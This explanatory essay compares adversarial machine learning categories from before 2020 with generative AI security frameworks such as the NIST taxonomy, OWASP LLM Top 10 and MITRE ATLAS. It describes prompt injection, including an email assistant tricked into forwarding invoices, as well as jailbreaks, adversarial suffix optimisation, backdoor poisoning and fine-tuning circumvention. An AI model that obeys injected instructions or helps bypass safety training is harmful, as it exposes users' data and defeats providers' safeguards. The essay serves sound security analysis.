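# Which Adversarial Machine Learning Categories Survived into Generative AI Frameworks

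## Attack categories before 2020 and the frameworks for generative AI

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and of defences against them. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Engineers feed data to a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's outputs fit the data. An attacker can tamper with the examples, look for inputs that the model handles wrongly, or query the model until its answers reveal information about its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves conventional attacks, such as breaking into the server that hosts a model, to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

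Adversarial machine learning developed around systems that classify things, such as spam filters, virus scanners and, later, image recognisers. NIST now calls systems that output a label or score predictive AI, and separates them from generative AI, which outputs text, images or other content. By 2019 researchers had largely settled on a handful of attack families for predictive AI. Once companies began to build products on large language models, standards bodies and security groups drew up new lists that kept some of the old names and added others, such as prompt injection and excessive agency. Whether the old names still mean what they did, and whether the added ones describe anything new, depends partly on the kind of list they appear in.

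### Four families of attack

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. Spam is an everyday example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers misspell the words that filters associate with junk mail and add words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the whole message into an attached image, where text filters could not read it.

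Poisoning means tampering with the data or model during training so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang et al., 2011) describes a "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them, it treats every ordinary word as evidence of spam, and a user who keeps losing legitimate email is likely to switch it off. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a model might read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign only when the stop sign carries the trigger.

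Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model on the prediction service BigML that graded people as good or bad credit risks. Researchers recovered it with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. A copy saves the attacker the cost of the original. It also lets them test evasion attacks in private, because inputs that fool one model often fool a similar one.

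The last family covers attacks on the privacy of the training data. Model inversion reconstructs features of that data, or of a hidden input, from a model's outputs. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a person's name and access to a face-recognition model to reconstruct the person's face well enough for crowd workers to pick its owner out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Membership alone can also be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

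Dividing the field into four categories is a convenience, and the sources that set its vocabulary each divided it differently. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on three axes without naming families: whether the attacker influences training ("causative") or only probes the finished system ("exploratory"), whether the attack is aimed at a particular target or at any, and whether it lets bad items through or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added privacy to this scheme in 2011. Biggio and Roli then put the familiar names in a table, with the attacker's goal along the top and the data under the attacker's control down the side. Extraction and inversion share one of the table's six cells, and two cells are empty.

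Two documents from 2019 carried the vocabulary beyond the research literature. One was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft numbered NISTIR 8269, which the institute withdrew in March 2023 in favour of the draft of its current taxonomy. The 2019 draft classed poisoning as an attack on training and evasion as an attack during use. It grouped extraction, inversion and membership inference as "oracle" attacks, since in all three the attacker sends inputs and observes the outputs.

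Siva Kumar and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and Harvard, listed eleven deliberate failures and six accidental ones. They judged that in seven of the eleven deliberate failures, including evasion, poisoning, model stealing, inversion and membership inference, the attacker breaks no traditional technical rules of access and sends queries or data as a legitimate user would. The other four involve a dishonest supplier, a compromised download or a conventional software exploit such as a buffer overflow. The team stressed this distinction because the software developers and lawyers who tried out the taxonomy kept translating machine learning failures into familiar software attacks. The argument over whether attacks on AI are ordinary software flaws therefore predates prompt injection.

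### How developers build a language model and an application around it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, producing a likely next token given everything before it. The standard account of how developers make one comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and Vassilev and colleagues use it to show where attackers can interfere. Later methods build on it.

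Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in raw internet text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers scrape this text from many sources whose contents they do not control, and no staff could read it all. The resulting base model has many abilities, some of them unwanted, and no particular tendency to answer questions or decline them.

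Instruction tuning, which Vassilev and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a much smaller and better set of examples, which pair prompts with the answers a good assistant would give. The model is still trained to predict the next token.

The next stage is preference training. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that its answers score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers rely on these two later stages to curb harmful output, so a provider's restrictions are partly encoded in the model's parameters, and further training can undo them.

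The maker of a spam filter might collect the data, train the model and run it alone, but with language models, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build products on it. One company trains a foundation model, a general model that many products share, and either publishes its parameters (the "weights") or keeps them and sells access through a programming interface. Other firms fine-tune the model or build software around it. A vulnerability in the foundation model can therefore affect many products, and each product adds further ways to attack it. How the developer releases the model also determines what an attacker can do. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model itself, while a customer of a hosted service can send queries and perhaps submit data for fine-tuning.

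An application calls a model by sending it a single stretch of text, whose maximum length is the model's context window. The text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, such as to act as a financial assistant and be concise. The conversation so far comes next, with the user's latest question. Many applications also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and add them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant about a company's cash flow, and the application fetches the company's quarterly announcements and adds them to the context before the model answers.

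The developer's instructions and the text of a third-party web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, not through separate channels. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security vulnerabilities of language model applications to this.

The application also decides what happens to the model's output. It may show the text to the user, insert it into a web page, or turn it into a command that runs without anyone looking. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a database query, or a terminal command, that the application runs when the model's output calls for it. An agent is an application that does this in a loop. The model's output selects a tool, the application runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next step. Text written by an outsider can enter at any turn of the loop and affect later actions.

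### Who publishes the frameworks, and what they list

NIST, a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as NIST AI 100-2. Staff of Cisco, Northeastern University and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the current edition, dated March 2025, and compliance is voluntary. The taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately and groups the attacks on each mainly by the attacker's goal: disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity or compromising privacy. The generative half adds misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the restrictions that a provider has placed on its own system. An index at the front gives every attack an identifier, but NIST has warned since June 2025 of an error on the index's first page.

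The Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community of security practitioners long known for its list of the ten chief risks of web applications. The first edition appeared in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The list ranks risks to applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the August 2026 edition with prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third, misinformation seventh and improper output handling last. OWASP (2026) attributes the list to hundreds of experts and to research on thousands of real incidents. Earlier editions relied more on the experts alone.

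OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists risks for software in which a model acts through tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, places those risks in tools, identities, supply chains and memory.

The remaining two frameworks belong to MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer intrusions, it groups techniques by tactical purpose, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is much older and lists types of flaw in software and hardware, most of them not specific to AI. For example, it has an entry for the flaw behind SQL injection, where a program lets a user's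 text run as a database command.

### Why the lists do not match line by line

Matching categories across these lists goes wrong because attacks, weaknesses and risks are different kinds of things, a distinction best explained in NIST's 2019 draft. Following NIST's guide to risk assessment, Tabassi and colleagues say that an assessor has to identify threats, vulnerabilities, the harm that may follow, and the likelihood of that harm. An attack is something an adversary does, so it belongs with the threats. A weakness is a property of the software, whether or not anyone exploits it. A risk includes all four elements. Tabassi and colleagues also separate consequences from attacks, because the consequences depend on the defences an attack meets and may differ from what the attacker intended.

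Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies. A stranger sends an email telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. On NIST's list this is one attack, indirect prompt injection, used to compromise privacy. On OWASP's list it involves at least two risks, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and a third, excessive agency, if the assistant had no need to write to outsiders. An analyst using ATLAS would record a sequence of techniques, from planting the text to extracting the data. An analyst using CWE would look for the weakness in the application that allowed the attack, perhaps a missing check on untrusted input or a program running with more privileges than it needed. These descriptions are compatible, but none of them corresponds to exactly one entry in another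 framework.

The lists also differ in scope. OWASP includes misinformation, which needs no attacker, while Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that don't involve adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. They include evasion of malware scanners, which OWASP leaves out because its list covers only risks to language model applications. Comparing the number of entries is also misleading, because prompt injection appears four times in the generative half of the NIST index, once under each goal it can serve, but only once in OWASP's list.

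OWASP says that the 2026 edition expands its mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list, and it has also published a separate "crosswalk" to established security and compliance frameworks. These mappings help security teams find related guidance, but entries that are mapped to each other are not necessarily the same category.

An attack can be missing from a top ten list because the editors ranked other risks higher or included it in a broader entry. Model extraction has no entry under its own name in the 2026 list, but that alone is poor evidence that attackers have stopped copying models.

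## What it means for a category to survive

A category can also keep its name while its meaning changes. Whether evasion or poisoning "survived" into generative AI therefore depends on what must carry over to count as survival.

### Five parts of an attack category

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge of the system. For comparing an old category with a newer one, these reduce to three parts: the attacker's access, when the attack happens, and the property of the system that it violates. Defenders will also want to compare the flaw that makes the attack possible and the remedy. Their NIST report discusses flaws and remedies at length but does not sort attacks by them.

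A spammer who misspells words to get past a filter has access only to the filter's inputs, and cannot touch the training data or look inside the model. The attack comes after training. NIST calls it an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes the system produce the result they want instead of the one its owner intended. The flaw is that the filter learned to associate certain spellings with spam, but a human reader can understand the message without those spellings. Retraining the filter on misspelled spam is a partial remedy.

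Generative AI changed the access part most visibly. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data; control of the model; control of its inputs at the time of use; control of its source code; the ability to send queries; and the ability to choose the labels on training examples. Their diagram for generative systems has only four: training data, the model, queries, and "resource control", meaning control over the documents or web pages that an application feeds to the model. A language model reads a stranger's web page as background to somebody else's request. A spam filter has no real equivalent of resource control, because the stranger's email is the thing it is judging.

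Comparing categories by the property they violate also takes care, because the terms vary. Security engineers usually say "confidentiality", but Vassilev and colleagues follow the machine learning habit of using "privacy" for both leaks of training data and theft of the model's parameters. Two attacks with the same goal in the NIST taxonomy can therefore have quite different victims.

### Three senses of survival

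The weakest sense is name survival, where a framework for generative AI has an entry with the old name, even if none of the five parts matches. Name survival is easy to check but unreliable even over a few years, because researchers give the same attack different names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) catalogued the attacks on large language models in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They found one of the best-known attacks, an automated search for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, under 29 names.

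Mechanism survival means that attackers still exploit the same flaw with the same kind of access, even if the attack's name changes. A plausible example is reconstruction, which NIST's index lists only for predictive AI, and data extraction, which it lists only for generative AI. Both may depend on memorisation, a model's tendency to retain details of individual training examples, and if so, they are the same attack under different names.

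Goal survival means that the attacker wants the same thing but gets it through a different flaw. Someone after private information in 2019 would have queried a model and worked back to its training data. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a vendor of AI testing tools, OWASP's 2026 entry for sensitive information disclosure also covers confidential data that escapes through logs, retrieved passages, or the text a model sends to a tool. A model with nothing private in its training data could still leak this information, because the application supplies it at the time of use.

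Remedies help distinguish categories whose mechanism survived from those where only the goal did. Differential privacy is a way of training a model that limits how much anyone can learn from it about a single record in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that its definition implies a limit on how successful membership inference can be. That limit doesn't depend on whether the model outputs a label or a paragraph, so the remedy carries over to generative models in principle, whatever the practical drawbacks for very large ones. Differential privacy doesn't protect a customer record that an application has pasted into the prompt, because that record didn't come from the training data.

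The test can mislead when one remedy works against unrelated attacks. Limiting how many queries a user can send makes it harder to copy a model or run up the owner's computing bill. OWASP now keeps both problems in one entry, which makes sense for an engineer setting limits but is little evidence that the attacks have anything else in common.

### Name survival in the NIST index

The predictive half of the NIST index has 16 lines. Clean-label poisoning appears twice, so there are 15 distinct identifiers. The generative half has 20 lines but only 13 identifiers, mainly because of the repeated entries for prompt injection. Five identifiers appear in both halves.

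| Family | Predictive identifiers | Also listed for generative AI | Listed for predictive AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 8 | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, supply-chain model poisoning | Clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, two further entries for model poisoning |
| Evasion | 2 | None | Evasion, black-box evasion |
| Privacy | 4 | Membership inference | Model extraction, reconstruction, property inference |
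| Resource exhaustion | 1 | None | Energy-latency attacks |

On this count, five of the old identifiers survived, a third of the total, and four of the five are forms of poisoning. Targeted poisoning makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs. In supply-chain model poisoning, a supplier has tampered with the model itself.

Not all ten missing identifiers represent attacks that have disappeared. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds training examples but does not control their labels. Pretraining on internet text uses no human labels, so the distinction is mostly irrelevant there. The two model poisoning entries cover tampering that damages a model's availability or integrity. Vassilev and colleagues say that model poisoning is most common in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. The supply-chain version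 is still included. The clean-label and model poisoning entries account for four of the ten, and the other six are the two evasion entries, model extraction, reconstruction, property inference and energy-latency attacks.

Other parts of the same document contradict the index on at least two of these. Vassilev and colleagues begin their generative AI chapter by listing data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction as attacks on predictive AI that also apply to generative systems. Their diagram of attacks on generative systems includes model extraction and "increased computation", the nearest thing to an energy-latency attack, but omits membership inference, which the index includes.

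Evasion is a less clear case. NIST's web page for the taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks for generative AI, while the document's introduction lists poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The web page may be a loose summary, and on its own it is weak evidence that NIST regards evasion as an attack on generative AI.

The chapter's text and diagram both include model extraction, but the index does not, so NIST most likely left it out by mistake. This would be a different mistake from the one NIST has acknowledged, which is on the index's first page. Extraction would belong on the second page, among the privacy attacks on generative AI. That page also lists "training data attacks" under privacy, although the matching label in the text is on a paragraph about training-time attacks, which is mostly about poisoning.

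The index is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a category disappeared. It is better evidence of what survived, because NIST is very unlikely to have reused an identifier for generative AI by accident.

### Property inference

Among the attacks missing from the generative half, property inference is the least represented in the newer lists. The attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as what fraction of the records belong to people of a certain ethnicity, whereas membership inference concerns a single record.

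Researchers define a successful attack through a game in which a challenger trains two models on data that differ only in the proportion of some sensitive attribute, say 30% in one and 50% in the other, and the attacker must tell which is which. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who win with full access to the model and others who win by sending queries. One team recovered the exact proportion. An attacker who can also poison the training data does better.

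This attack doesn't require the model to be a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration against generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of model that produces images and other content. They also report that differential privacy has done badly as a defence. That makes sense, because the method hides the contribution of each individual record, and a fact about the whole dataset can remain true when any one record is removed.

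Property inference has no identifier in NIST's generative half and no entry in any edition of the OWASP list, although no one has found a general defence against it. This is possibly because the privacy stakes look low for a foundation model trained largely on public web pages. They are higher when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records. A bank, for example, might mind much more if someone learned what share of all complaints concerned fraud than if they learned that one particular complaint was in the training data.

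### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP has published three editions, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026. Respan traces each entry through the editions, and the table below gives the ranks. A dash means the entry did not exist in that edition.

| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | |
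| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Supply chain vulnerabilities (2023) |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Training data poisoning (2023) |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Model denial of service (2023) |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Overreliance (2023) |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | System prompt leakage (2025) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | |
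| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Insecure output handling (2023) |
| No longer a separate entry | 10 | – | – | Model theft |
| No longer a separate entry | 7 | – | – | Insecure plugin design |

Hidden context exposure is the extraction of text that an application gives the model but does not show the user, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the numerical index that an application searches to find relevant documents.

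Of the attack families that researchers had settled on by 2019, only model theft and poisoning have ever had an OWASP entry under a similar name. Model theft had one in 2023. Poisoning has had one in every edition, partly because OWASP broadened the term. The 2023 entry was about training data, but Respan describes the 2026 version as covering any point at which a system takes in or reuses data, including the documents an application retrieves to answer a question. Tampering with those documents would not have counted as poisoning in the older vocabulary, because no model is being trained on them at that point.

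OWASP also chose not to add entries in 2026, arguing that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. It put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. The document roughly tripled in length, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), but still has ten entries. This approach will keep the category names stable while the attacks they cover change. The list also leaves many risks from autonomous agents to OWASP's separate agentic list.

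Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) names the nine frameworks in OWASP's new mapping appendix, and the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues is not among them. The appendix therefore does not settle which OWASP entries match which NIST attacks. The two NIST documents it includes are the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, which is about managing the risks of generative AI.

MITRE ATLAS keeps more of the old vocabulary than OWASP does. Its 2025 versions had techniques for evading a model and for poisoning training data, and they grouped membership inference, model inversion and model extraction together as ways of getting information out through a model's query interface. Prompt injection and jailbreaking had separate entries. ATLAS does not divide its catalogue into predictive and generative AI, so a technique can stay there because it works on image classifiers. An old name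 in ATLAS therefore shows that the attack still matters somewhere, but not necessarily for language models.

### The 2026 vote and the incident record

For 2026, the OWASP project checked practitioners' votes against 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders feared that a single noisy year of data could outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people.

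Votes and incidents matched closely on sensitive information disclosure, and both supported moving excessive agency up. They differed most on misinformation, which voters put near the bottom and the incident record put near the top. The most awkward result was for prompt injection, which voters ranked first but which would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone.

It is unclear how prompt injection then stayed first. If OWASP had averaged ranks, with the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5, because it came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents. Sensitive information disclosure, if second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. Even if it had come seventh on incidents, it would have won with 3.25. So either OWASP combined something more detailed than ranks, such as vote totals in which prompt injection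 had a very large lead, or the editors' judgment played a part. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank, but Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason prompt injection kept its place.

OWASP calls that explanation a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects effective defence, and the underlying danger is as large as practitioners believe.

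This could be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it. A high count would have shown that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP considers the low count compatible with the same conclusion. To distinguish strong defences from a modest threat, we would need to know how many attacks failed, or compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones. The incident data allows neither because it only covers things that went wrong. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet the votes and incidents match in that category, so defences would have to be causing the mismatch only for prompt injection.

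The project's supporters also describe the defences in ways that are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. The explanation is more plausible if the effective defences are in the software around the model. If an application does not let its model send email, an instruction to send some, injected through a malicious web page, can succeed against the model without causing harm, and nobody files a report.

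The way people record incidents may explain as much as the defences do. Someone classifying the case of the forwarded invoices could reasonably label it as a leak of sensitive information or as excessive agency. If classifiers tended to label incidents by their consequences, prompt injection would score low however often it was the cause. The sources matter as well, because vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws found in a particular product that its maker can fix, and a general weakness of language models fits that format badly. A database of AI harms will naturally contain many cases of chatbots giving false information, which would help explain why misinformation ranks high.

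Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of the vote. The voters have a good argument for this, since models lack separate channels for instructions and data, but that argument was available before anyone counted incidents.

### Published attacks by type

The categories rank differently again when measured by attacks in research papers. Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks took their 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools. They used a Gemini model to extract every attack the papers mentioned, merged duplicates, and sorted the resulting 2,521 attacks by type.

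| Type of attack | Distinct attacks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 1,350 | 712 |
| Prompt injection | 267 | 192 |
| Service disruption | 103 | 49 |
| Information disclosure | 84 | 55 |
| Decoding manipulation (interfering with how the model picks its next token) | 62 | 44 |

Another 492 entries are methods for generating attacks. Together with the five types, they total 2,358, and the published breakdown does not account for the remaining 163. Jailbreaking makes up 72% of the attacks in the table but has never had an OWASP entry under its own name. Prompt injection, which OWASP has always ranked first, is a distant second in the literature.

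The count excludes poisoning because Iyer and colleagues included only attacks on finished models, setting aside 414 types of training-phase attack their search found. Their sorting was fairly accurate, since human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 classifications. The choice of papers is less reliable, because Promptfoo has not published its criteria for including a paper, and a company that sells security testing may well favor jailbreaks over attacks on privacy.

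Iyer and colleagues argue that if the database over-represents popular topics, this would only strengthen their conclusion that the rarer categories are understudied. But that bias seems to weaken the conclusion, because the rarer categories would then get more attention in the wider literature than the count suggests.

The trend over time is probably more reliable, provided that Promptfoo's practices stayed roughly constant. In the second half of 2023, 92% of distinct attacks aimed to get harmful output past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, and the share of attacks that hijack a system or its tools had grown from 5% to 16%.

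### Energy-latency attacks and unbounded consumption

Energy-latency attacks show that a category can survive in one of the three senses but not in another. The attacker makes a model use so much computation that it slows down or becomes too expensive to run. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack that needs only the ability to send queries, and they say that researchers had developed it for both image and language tasks. The name does not appear in the generative half of their index or in any edition of the OWASP list.

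The goal of denial of service has survived. OWASP had an entry for denial of service in 2023, renamed it "unbounded consumption" in 2025 to include runaway costs, and moved it from tenth place to sixth in 2026. The 2026 text emphasises what Invicti calls cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. The entry is also wider than the old attack, since it covers copying a model through mass querying. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out in ReversingLabs that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget with no attacker involved.

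The mechanism has changed more. A typical image classifier passes each input through its network once, so an attacker has to search for unusual inputs that make that single pass take longer or use more power. A language model runs its network again for every token it produces, so an attacker can increase the computation just by getting a longer answer. Cohen describes how one request to an agent may lead to dozens or hundreds of operations through extended reasoning, calls to outside services and repeated retries. Iyer and colleagues cite a published attack that multiplied the number of tokens by 46.

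Their classification gives only a rough idea of how much of the old method remains, because the team added some categories by reasoning about possible threats, without a published example. It has 27 kinds of attack that disrupt a service. Thirteen work by giving the model instructions, and four more plant instructions in outside material, for example to trigger costly tool calls. Older attacks could not work in these 17 ways, because an ordinary classifier does not follow instructions. Another seven exploit the model's internal workings, which is closer to the original idea.

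Remedies have had to change because a cap on the number of requests is a weak defence when one request can cost a hundred times as much as another. The 2026 OWASP entry recommends limits on tokens and spending, along with automatic cut-offs for agents. Developers have no standard way to check how well such limits work. None of the six public benchmarks for attacks on language models that Iyer and colleagues examined tests for service disruption.

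## Evasion and jailbreaks

Evasion is missing from the generative half of the NIST index, yet jailbreaks make up most of the published attacks on language models that Iyer and colleagues counted. If jailbreaks count as evasion, a category that seems to have vanished is the largest one in generative AI. Whether they do depends a good deal on how strictly one defines evasion.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

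Researchers who study image classifiers usually mean something narrower by evasion than any change that makes a trained model get an input wrong, and they can write it as a formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem like this:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *δ* is the change the attacker adds. The loss *L* grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, so the attacker looks for the *δ* that makes *L* as large as possible. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. For images, it usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount, such as 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

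The limit keeps changes small enough that the original label still applies, so any other answer is an error. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be right.

Mądry and colleagues built a defence from the same formula. The defender chooses the parameters that make the attacker's best result as poor as possible, on average over the data:

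$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In practice, the defender attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images, a method called adversarial training. If the defender could make the loss tiny for every change in *S*, no attack within *S* would work. Mądry and colleagues partly succeeded. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time, and their model for small colour photographs was right 46% of the time.

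### Jailbreaks and misuse enablement

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce output its provider has restricted. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a "direct prompting" attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. Prompt injection differs in that untrusted text overrides an application's instructions, often harming the user, although the two overlap.

Jailbreaks serve misuse enablement, the extra attacker goal that the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) lists for generative AI. Misuse enablement means getting around technical restrictions on a model, such as safety training or a system prompt. The taxonomy does not divide this goal by subject, because the same techniques often work against restrictions on different subjects.

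A jailbreak already counts as an integrity violation under NIST's definition, since the provider intended the model to refuse, so a separate goal was not strictly necessary. The separate goal does, however, distinguish attacks by who is harmed. A spammer who gets past a filter harms the person who relies on it, whereas a jailbroken model gives its user what the user asked for, and any harm falls on the provider or somebody outside the conversation.

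Misuse enablement also covers attacks that do not depend on a clever input. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. The attacker does not need to keep the model useful for anyone else. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the equivalent attack on an image classifier would be trivial, because an attacker who could retrain the classifier could train it to be inaccurate.

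The table compares evasion in the narrow sense with jailbreaks on the five parts of an attack category.

| Part | Evasion | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the input, sometimes with knowledge of the model's parameters | Queries as a user, sometimes with knowledge of the model's parameters |
| Timing | After training | After training |
| Property violated | Integrity | The provider's restrictions on use |
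| Flaw | The model relies on features that people would ignore | Safety training covers too few kinds of input, or conflicts with the training to follow instructions |
| Remedy | Adversarial training and certified methods, within a stated limit on the change | Safety training, filters and monitoring, with no stated limit on the input |

Evasion and jailbreaks match fairly well on timing and access. The two sides disagree about the other three rows, and they mostly base their arguments on different kinds of jailbreak.

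### From universal triggers to adversarial suffixes

The best evidence that jailbreaks descend from evasion is a line of work that began with image classifiers. Researchers had found that a single small pattern, added to almost any image, could make a classifier wrong. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted this to text. They searched for a short string of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input at all:

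$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \left[ L(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

In this formula, *t* is an ordinary input from a collection *T*, *t*<sub>adv</sub> is the added string (the trigger), *f* is the model, and *ỹ* is the output the attacker wants. In evasion, an attacker can push the model away from the right label or towards a particular wrong one. The formula describes the second kind, averaged over many inputs.

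Adding a one-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second. Adding a three-word trigger to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Wallace and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A text generator has no single wrong label to target, so they replaced *ỹ* with about thirty racist statements they had written, and searched automatically for a trigger that made similar text likely whatever the user typed. The trigger they found using the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so the attack broke no restriction, but it otherwise looks much like a later jailbreak.

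These triggers were mostly strings of unrelated words that a reader would notice at once. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) described classifier triggers that looked natural to people and were therefore harder to detect.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker adds after a request the model would normally refuse. The search does not try to specify a complete harmful answer. As Rando and colleagues describe it, the search maximises the probability that the model begins with words of agreement. Written in the same style as the earlier objectives, with *q* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *a* for the opening words, it is:

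$$\max_{s} \; \log p(a \mid q, s)$$

To find one suffix for many requests, an attacker averages over *q*, just as Wallace and colleagues averaged over *t*. Vassilev and colleagues use the 2019 name, universal adversarial triggers, for this whole class of attack, and note that researchers designed some of the optimisation techniques behind jailbreaks to attack language classifiers.

Evasion attacks and jailbreaks can also transfer between models. Inputs that fool one classifier often fool a similar one, and universal triggers carry over between language models. Vassilev and colleagues note that a string found on a model with public weights may therefore work on a closed service.

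The shared mathematics is less useful to attackers in text than in images. The brightness of a pixel can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) reliably guides the next step. Tokens have no intermediate values, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as inefficient and close to random. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that the 2023 method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a suffix of only 20 tokens. They judge current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

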